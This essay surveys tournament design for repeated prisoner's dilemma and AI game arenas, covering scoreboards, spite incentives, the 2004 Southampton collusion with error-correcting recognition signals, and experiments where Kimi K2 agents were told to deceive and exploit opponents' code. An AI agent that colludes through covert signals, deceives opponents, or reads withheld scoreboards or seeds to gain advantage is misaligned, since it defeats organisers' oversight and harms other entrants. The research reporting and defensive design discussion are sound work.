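Kaggle separates the matches it streams for viewers from those it uses to rank models. In February 2026, it streamed three days of chess, poker and Werewolf with commentary by the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura and professional poker players, as Kelly (2026) announced in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*. The poker event was a knockout, which is exciting to watch but leaves a lot to luck. The ranking that Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues analyse comes from a separate round robin of 900,000 hands, in which each pair of models played every deal twice, swapping cards the second time.

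Smaller platforms offer social dilemma games. Policy Arena's *Built-in Games* lists the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt, public goods and a shared resource, and fixed strategies, learning agents and language models can all play them. A researcher could start from such a platform and add replays like Softmax's and versioned releases like Kaggle's.

### From a curve back to the moves

The main chart of a live run shows each agent's recent average score. It also needs to show uncertainty. A thin line for each completed run with the same settings, drawn behind a thick line for the current run, does this better than a band calculated from the rounds of one run, which covers only chance variation within that run. Averaging the completed runs and drawing a band around the average would hide a split between cooperative and defecting runs.

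Next to the chart belongs a grid of who cooperates with whom. For the four classic strategies in 200-round matches, it looks like this. Each cell gives how often the agent in the row cooperated with the agent in the column:

| | Always cooperate | Always defect | Tit for Tat | Win-stay-lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **Always defect** | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
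| **Tit for Tat** | 100% | 0.5% | 100% | 100% |
| **Win-stay-lose-shift** | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

In a grid of cooperation rates, exploitation appears as a difference between a cell and its mirror image across the diagonal. Against Always Defect, Always Cooperate has a cooperation rate of 100 percent and gets no cooperation in return, while Tit for Tat's rate is half a percent. Knight and colleagues drew such a grid for Axelrod's second tournament, then another showing the differences, which were close to zero among the top programs and larger lower down. With 1,000 agents the grid has a million cells, so no pattern is visible until the rows are grouped by similar strategy.

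A third panel shows the strategies over time. If the platform has to estimate an agent's strategy from its moves, the panel can show each conditional probability of cooperating as a line with a margin of error. It can break the line wherever the situation for that probability hasn't come up lately, since continuing at the old value would make a guess look like a measurement. For Q-learners with a one-round memory, the snapshots give the strategy exactly, and a strip with a different colour for each of the 16 possible strategies is easier to read than four lines.

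Readers should be able to trace every point on these charts back to the moves behind it. The program that draws a point therefore has to store the run, match and round numbers that went into it. Clicking on a dip in the score then opens the list of matches in that window. Choosing a match opens its two rows of letters, and choosing a round shows what each agent saw, what it intended, whether noise interfered, and, for a language model, the prompt and the full reply.

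Viewers also need help finding the important moments in a long match. For chess, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues used the Stockfish engine to estimate each side's chance of winning after every move. The curves showed that the models were roughly level in the opening and diverged in the middle of the game. In a repeated dilemma, the platform can mark the first defection, each accident, and each return to mutual cooperation without an engine.

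### Delay, averages and rank order

A live table includes only finished matches, which are a biased sample. When matches end at random, the short ones finish first, and short matches favor defectors. Against Tit for Tat, an agent that always defects earns 1.40 points a round over ten rounds but 1.04 over a hundred, so it will look better in the first few minutes than in the complete results. Slow agents are also at a disadvantage. A language model that needs a minute per move has a low total just because it has played less.

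The table can avoid both problems by updating only after every pair has finished the same set of matches, and by showing the number of the last match included. Plomecka and colleagues include unfinished games in the scheduler's counts, so that it doesn't schedule them twice, but leave them out of the ratings until they have a result.

Averaging can hide short events. If a chart 1,000 pixels wide covers a million rounds, each pixel stands for 1,000 rounds. Fifty rounds of mutual defection in the middle of mutual cooperation lower that pixel's average from 3 to 2.9, a drop too small to notice. Drawing the lowest and highest short-term averages within each pixel, as well as the mean, keeps the defection visible.

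Sorting agents by score gives them different ranks even when their scores barely differ. On the Battle Royale page, the third player was 0.0 rating points behind the second, and the page gave no margin of error for either. It would be more accurate to let agents share a place until there is enough evidence that one is better.

Some rating systems also produce curves that rise even if the program never changes. Johns Hopkins APL's *Ranking Protocol*, for a variant of chess with hidden pieces, hides a program until it has played ten games and subtracts a fifth of the uncertainty from its rating. This stops lucky newcomers from topping the table. But as the uncertainty shrinks, the rating climbs by about 20 points between the tenth game and the hundredth, and by another 20 after that. An observer would probably mistake this rise on a chart for learning.

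The zero point of a rating scale can also move. Within a single release, Kaggle sets the weakest model's rating to zero, so adding a weaker model would raise every other model's rating. To compare releases, Plomecka and colleagues instead hold constant the average rating of a group of unchanged models. Fixed baseline strategies can serve as that group in a dilemma, although raw points per round against those baselines are simpler and have no zero point to adjust.

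Some live displays are delayed on purpose. On dev.fun, an arena where AI agents play poker, every action comes with a short public message explaining it. dev.fun's *game modes* states that the public stream runs one hand late because agents would otherwise read their opponents' messages during the hand and exploit them. A repeated dilemma in which language models write out their reasoning has the same problem, but a delay of one round would reveal nearly as much as no delay, so the display should not show a match until it is over.

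Seeds need the same protection. In a match with a random ending, the seed determines which round is the last and which moves noise will flip, so an agent that knew the seed could defect in the final round without facing retaliation. Softmax treats a fresh, secret seed as part of a game's security for this reason. It also warns designers not to send hidden information to a viewer's browser and rely on the page to conceal it. Once the run is finished, the seeds no longer help an agent win, so the operator can publish them for checking the results.

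## How public scores and strategies change what entrants do

Publishing the results of a finished run can change the next one. Researchers use the results to check claims and look for causes, so more detail is nearly always better for them. But the people who submit agents use the same results to write their next entries, and agents that are still playing may use them too, which makes the information part of the game.

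How much an agent gains from seeing scores depends on which scores the platform shows it. The surviving code from Axelrod's second tournament, which Knight and colleagues restored, gave each program both players' cumulative scores in the match before every move. A program could have worked these out from the moves, so they added little information. An agent could learn more from a table of scores for the whole tournament, such as which of its partners was its closest rival.

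### Prizes for rank

In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld argues that prizes for rank, unlike prizes for an agent's own points, give entrants a reason to make their rivals do worse. Oesterheld's example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which players occasionally get a chance to remove 100 points from their opponent's score, undetected and without losing any points themselves. A player who cares only about its own points has no reason to do this, but one who cares about rank always does, and would even give up a few points for the chance.

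In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, an agent has few ways to hurt an opponent without losing many points itself. If it defects throughout a ten-round match against Tit for Tat, it scores 16 points less than if it had cooperated throughout, and its opponent scores 21 less. The agent gains 5 points relative to that opponent but loses 16 relative to everyone else. Defecting for this purpose makes sense only if the two are far ahead of the field and the agent can recognise its rival. Oesterheld likewise guesses that spite matters little in the simple tournaments held so far, and more in complex games or when few entrants have a realistic chance of winning.

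One solution is to pay entrants in proportion to their points, but this pays people just for entering, and charging an entry fee to prevent this might bring the contest under gambling law. Prestige also tends to go to the winner whatever the organiser pays.

A leaderboard can select for spite even when a learning agent is rewarded with its own payoffs and doesn't learn spite from the rankings. Its developer may try many settings and resubmit whichever one ranks highest.

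### Two groups that play each other

Oesterheld proposes splitting the entrants at random into two groups. Each agent plays every agent in the other group and none in its own. The organiser ranks each group separately, so an agent can't improve its rank by lowering an opponent's score.

Splitting the field gives each agent a smaller sample of opponents. With 40 entrants, an ordinary round robin tests each agent against 39 others. The article gives 19 as the number after the split, although two equal groups would give each agent 20 opponents. If opponents vary equally in both designs, the sampling error in an agent's average grows by about 40 percent. Comparisons within a group are less affected, because everyone in it faces the same opponents. The smaller sample also matters less as the field grows, but so does the problem the split addresses, since a randomly chosen opponent is less likely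 to be a close rival.

The design works for agents that carry nothing from one match to the next. With learning agents, spite can return indirectly. An agent in A that exploits its partners in B may teach them to defect, and those partners then defect against its rivals in A. The operator can prevent this by using frozen copies of the agents for the ranked matches.

Outsiders can also undo the split. If the organiser publishes the entries, anyone can run an ordinary round robin and announce a single winner, and even with only the scores, anyone can put both groups into one table. The combined table is unfair in a small contest because the groups faced different opponents, but it becomes more accurate as the groups grow. Once a combined ranking carries prestige, entrants have a reason to be spiteful again.

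One countermeasure is to publish each score only as a distance from the top score in its group. Oesterheld points out that this fails if both groups contain nearly the same strategy. Suppose an agent that always defects finishes 0.9 points per round behind the leader of A, and another finishes 0.6 behind the leader of B. If the two defectors earned about the same, A's leader scored about 0.3 points per round more than B's. Publishing only the rankings prevents this calculation, but it hides how close the contest was. It may also encourage risky entries, because a close second place earns less recognition.

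Withholding the entries hurts researchers even more. Without the surviving code from Axelrod's second tournament, Knight and colleagues could not have found out how much Tit for Tat's win owed to luck, or how it would have fared against newer strategies. In a prisoner's dilemma, where the reward for spite is small, permanent secrecy does more harm than good. In a game where entrants can hurt rivals at little loss to themselves, the two-group design is worth using even if the scores are public, since many outsiders won't bother to publish their own ranking.

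### What Axelrod's entrants did with the first results

All the entrants to Axelrod's second tournament had read the analysis of the first, and each knew that the others had too. The analysis explained Tit for Tat's success and described more forgiving programs that would have beaten it. The rules allowed people to submit someone else's program, but only Anatol Rapoport submitted Tit for Tat.

Axelrod describes two lessons that entrants drew. One was to be nice and forgiving. The other was that if everyone else was going to be nice and forgiving, an entrant could gain by exploiting them. TESTER, for example, defects in the first round to test its opponent's response. If the opponent ever defects, TESTER cooperates and then plays Tit for Tat. Otherwise it cooperates in rounds two and three, then defects in alternate rounds.

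A program that retaliates only after two defections in a row never punishes TESTER, because TESTER never defects twice in a row. Once TESTER settles into defecting every other round, it averages 4 points a round and the other program averages 1.5. Tit for Tat retaliates in the second round, TESTER goes back to cooperating, and each scores one point less than if both had cooperated throughout. Another program, TRANQUILIZER, cooperates for one or two dozen rounds before trying an occasional defection, and defects more often if the other program doesn't retaliate.

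The exploiters hurt the forgiving programs without doing well themselves. TRANQUILIZER came 27th and TESTER 46th. Tit for Tat benefited from both groups. The programs that tested for weakness could not exploit it, and many of the other programs were written with it in mind. Axelrod suggests that part of its success came from rules "designed to do well with it", which meant cooperating with it.

Tit for Tat's second victory is therefore not an independent replication of its first. *A new preprint* (2025), a blog post announcing the reproduction of the tournament, argues that the field suited Tit for Tat so well that generalising from it is a mistake. It is hard to tell how much the publicity contributed to this, because the entrants and match lengths also changed between tournaments. The share of nice entries hardly changed, from 8 of 14 in the first tournament to 39 of 62 in the second. The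 clearest effects are in particular programs, such as the resubmitted versions of Downing and the rule that waits for two defections before retaliating, both of which the first report had recommended.

### The team that won in 2004

Two competitions marked the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's book, in July 2004 and April 2005 according to *The iterated prisoners' dilemma*, the organisers' account. They included matches with noise, and they explicitly invited researchers to enter more than one program. A group at the University of Southampton entered 112 of the 223 programs in the first competition. (The blog post *Rumors of Tit-for-Tat's Death Greatly Exaggerated* (2004) quotes a press report that gives 60, but the larger number comes from the entrants' own accounts.)

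Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007), in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament*, explain how their entries worked. They formed four teams of 28, each with a leader and ordinary members. The programs couldn't communicate outside the game, so each one opened with a fixed sequence of moves that identified it. What happened next depended on whom it had met:

- A member that recognised its leader cooperated for the rest of the match, while the leader defected.
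- Two members cooperated with each other.
- A member that met a stranger always defected.
- A leader that met a stranger played Tit for Tat.

In a 200-round match without noise, a leader earns almost 1,000 points against a member, and an outsider earns about 200. Mutual cooperation would earn either of them 600. Each member therefore raises its leader's score by about 400 points and lowers each outsider's by about 400, so 27 members can widen the gap between leader and outsider by up to 21,600 points.

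Noise could corrupt the opening signal, so the team used error-correcting codes, which add enough redundancy for the receiver to repair mistakes. The 2004 entries used a seven-move signal that survived one flipped move. If noise flips one move in ten, both players recognise each other in 72 percent of matches, compared with 23 percent if all seven moves have to arrive intact. In 2005 the team used a 15-move signal that survived three flipped moves, which raises the figure to 89 percent.

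Southampton took the first three places in the league without noise. The winner scored 117,057 points, and the best entry from outside the team, grim trigger, scored 100,611. Rogers and colleagues give a winning margin of 13 percent, probably for the league with noise. The University of Southampton (2004) announced that its solution "beats the standard tit-for-tat strategy", although the winning leader used Tit for Tat against everyone outside its team. In the group's own simulations with 18 competitors and 10 percent noise, a leader with four members averaged 2.57 points a round, compared with 2.10 for an ordinary Tit for Tat player in the same field.

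The collusion also distorted the ranking of everyone else. *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, by Slany and Kienreich, describes the competition from the perspective of rival entrants. Their best independent program, OmegaTitForTat, finished seven points behind grim trigger. The paper explains that half of the field defected against strangers, and that grim trigger lost the fewest points to such programs by stopping cooperation after one defection. OmegaTitForTat lost points by repeatedly trying to restore cooperation.

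Slany and Kienreich had colluding entries of their own. They submitted more than 10,000 numbered "clones" to serve one leader, but the organisers accepted only one. Without the organisers noticing, they also entered part of their team under the name of an invented student, Constantin Ionescu, writing from a free Romanian email account with deliberate spelling mistakes.

The 2004 result led many more researchers to submit teams in 2005, just as Axelrod's first report had changed the entries for his second tournament. Members of different teams took three of the top four places in the league without noise. The leader of Slany and Kienreich's team won that league with the help of 20 others. Southampton again won the league with noise, by 5 percent.

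### Defences against collusion

In 2005 the organisers limited each institution to 20 programs and added a league that allowed only one program per entrant. Such limits work only if the organiser knows who is behind each entry, and the invented student shows how easily someone can evade them.

Another defence is to score the population over many generations. According to *Collective Strategies with a Master-slave Mechanism Dominate in Spatial Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2018), the servants soon die out under evolutionary dynamics, and their masters then have nobody left to exploit. This is sound when the servants score badly, but in noisy matches they may not. Rogers and colleagues tested three alternative formats with 18 competitors and 10 percent noise. The table shows how often a member of the team won:

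| Format | Leader and one member | Leader and four members |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary round robin | 48% | 96% |
| Successful programs gain copies over generations | 61% | 94% |
| Repeatedly remove the program with the lowest total so far | 77% | 100% |
| Repeatedly remove the lowest scorer of the latest round robin | 46% | 55% |

When there were four ordinary members, they earned more than any outsider because they kept cooperating with one another through accidents that set off mutual retaliation between other programs. Removing the weakest programs therefore removed outsiders first. The last format reduced the team's success, which Rogers and colleagues attribute to chance because each removal depended on a single noisy tournament. A team with 5 of the 23 programs still won 55 percent of the time in that format.

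An operator can also look for signs of recognition in the grid of who cooperates with whom. A servant cooperates with one partner that constantly defects against it, and defects against almost everyone else. To test a suspect, the operator can play a frozen copy of it against a scripted program that copies the partner's opening moves and then defects. If the suspect cooperates, the operator repeats the test with a different opening. The new opening has to differ by more than one move, because an error-correcting code is designed to tolerate a single change. The script may also need to copy more than the opening. Slany and Kienreich's programs repeated their signal every 8 to 26 rounds, and the leader used each exchange to indicate when the next one was due.

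These tests can raise false alarms. In the 2005 league for single entries, three programs finished below the random player, and Slany and Kienreich suspected them of deliberately helping the winner, APavlov. Two of them cooperated steadily with APavlov while it defected. But they treated Slany and Kienreich's own entry, OmegaTitForTat, the same way, and the pair knew they had made no such arrangement. They concluded that both leading programs had triggered the behaviour by accident while trying to correct mistakes.

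Slany and Kienreich also proved that no program can detect collusion in every case. For any program M, an entrant could write an entry that runs M first and plays the agreed moves only if M stops. A perfect collusion detector could then tell whether any program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible. This matters little in practice because a tournament sets a time limit for each move, so the operator can play the match and see what happens. Deciding whether two entrants intended to collude is harder.

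Organisers can make collusion useless more easily than they can prove it. Oesterheld's two-group design prevents teammates from helping their leader if the organiser puts all of a team's entries in the same group. They then never play the leader or the rivals it is ranked against, so they can't feed it points or lower those rivals' scores. The organiser still has to know who belongs to which team. Publishing the moves after each competition also helps, because outsiders can then learn the leader's signal and use it to exploit its teammates next time, so the team would need a new signal for every competition.

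### Agents that read one another's code

Agents can recognise a partner by its opening moves, but this is slow and unreliable. If they can read one another's code, they can recognise a partner before the first move and can cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once.

Suppose each player submits a program, and each program receives the other's code before it chooses. One such program cooperates if the other code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, the programs cooperate and each player earns 3 points. If one player switches to any other program, the other program defects, and the player who switched earns at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching, so the two programs form a program equilibrium, a term Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004.

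This program is fragile, because one extra space in either code leads both players to defect. A more flexible program doesn't need the other player's code to match its own. It cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5 percent, and otherwise simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. Two such programs may simulate each other in a chain, but with probability 1 the chain ends when one of them cooperates outright, after 20 steps on average. Every program in the chain copies that move, so both players cooperate. Against this program, a player who submits "always defect" earns 5 points in 5 percent of games and 1 point in the rest, for an average of 1.2. However, simulation takes computing time, and a tournament needs a rule for programs that never finish.

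Open code helps colluders for the same reason. A program that cooperates only with its own copies behaves like a Southampton team member that always recognizes its teammates. If several entrants agree to submit the same program, they can cooperate with one another and defect against everyone else. Whether cooperation becomes widespread or stays within a cartel depends on how many different programs each agent cooperates with.

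### Language models in open-source games

Language models can write such programs and read those written by others. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested how well models read them. Their SPARC benchmark contains 239 human-written strategies from the Axelrod-Python library. The model reads the code and predicts whether the strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

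To check whether models relied on familiar names, the researchers made two further versions of each program. One removed the comments and the names of the strategies, and the other replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. These are some of the results:

| Model | Original code | Strategy names hidden | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, asked to reason step by step | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
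| GPT-4.1, asked to reason step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small, asked to reason step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering at once | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

The small drop in the last column suggests that the better models follow the logic of the code and don't just recognise the name Tit for Tat. All of these models are now old. A model that always gave the more common answer would be right at least half the time, so 85 percent is less impressive than it sounds. The benchmark also doesn't test what a strategy does after a defection, which an agent needs to know when deciding whether it can exploit its opponent. Always cooperate, Tit for Tat and grim trigger all get the same label because none of them defects against a steady cooperator.

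Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of one model, Kimi K2, play the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game. In each of ten stages, both agents wrote a program, and the two programs played ten rounds. Before writing, each agent could read its opponent's program from the previous stage and the history of play. The programs could also read each other's current code while they ran. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. They ran each pairing ten times.

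The agents reacted strongly to what they read. A second language model, GPT-4o, compared each new program with the opponent's previous one, and from the second stage on it classified only 9.9 percent of the new programs as developed independently. The honest agents mostly wrote defences against their opponents' methods, and the deceptive agents tried to exploit them most often. All three types tended to earn most against honest partners but exploited those partners only moderately.

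The agents' programs inspected the opponent's code most often in the first stage. Inspection then fell sharply as agents responded instead to how the opponent had played. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs also became simpler, and many ended up as variants of Tit for Tat. In the Coin Game, they grew more complicated because they had to plan movements on a board.

To see which type would last, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner applied replicator dynamics to the average payoffs. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximisers took over from every starting mixture. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the honest or the deceptive agents could take over, depending on the starting mixture. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner call these outcomes approximate program equilibria, but the calculation compares only three sets of instructions. In a true program equilibrium, no player could gain by switching to any other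 program. The experiments also used a single model and two players at a time, so they can't show whether groups of agents would use open code to form cartels.

Making agents transparent doesn't guarantee cooperation. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite an earlier experiment in which transparent agents trained by reinforcement learning failed to reach cooperative equilibria. A testbed should therefore compare runs with open code to matching runs in which the code stays hidden.

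### Workable disclosure rules

In a run without outside entrants, observers can see everything at once, as long as the agents can't. A competition needs more rules, because whatever the public sees also reaches the entrants. The simplest solution is to lock all entries when a season begins. Entrants can then study the scores and moves as they appear, but can't act on them until the next season. These rules would suit a locked season:

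| Information | Public, including entrants | Agents in the run |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | After each complete set of matches | Own matches only |
| Moves | After each match | Own matches only |
| Code and prompts | After the season | Never, except in an open-source game |
| Results against held-out opponents | Once, after the season | Never |
| Code of held-out opponents | When the operator replaces them | Never |

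The operator can publish a checksum of each entry at the start, so anyone can later confirm that the released code is the code that played. Researchers who need the code earlier can have it if they agree not to enter.

How long to withhold the code depends on the purpose of the competition. Releasing it between seasons lets entrants build on one another's work, but they will then design strategies for the previous field, as Axelrod's entrants did. An operator who wants to know how strategies fare against less prepared opponents can withhold the code until the next season's entries are in. Entrants then work from code that is a season out of date, and researchers wait a few more months for it. In either case, each season's results need their own label, because a rise in the average score may come from entrants studying the previous field.

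A testbed needs to show agents and observers different information. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner showed each agent's written description of its strategy to the model that judged the programs, but not to the opponent. A testbed can likewise show observers a language model's reasoning and hide it from opponents. It also has to block agents from the public scoreboard, since a language model with a web browser could look up its next opponent's record.

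The held-out opponents from the baseline collection need protection even if their code stays secret, because an entrant who can upload a new version every hour and see its score against them can keep whatever changes raise that score. Reporting these results only once a season prevents this, and replacing some of the opponents each season limits what entrants can carry over to the next one.
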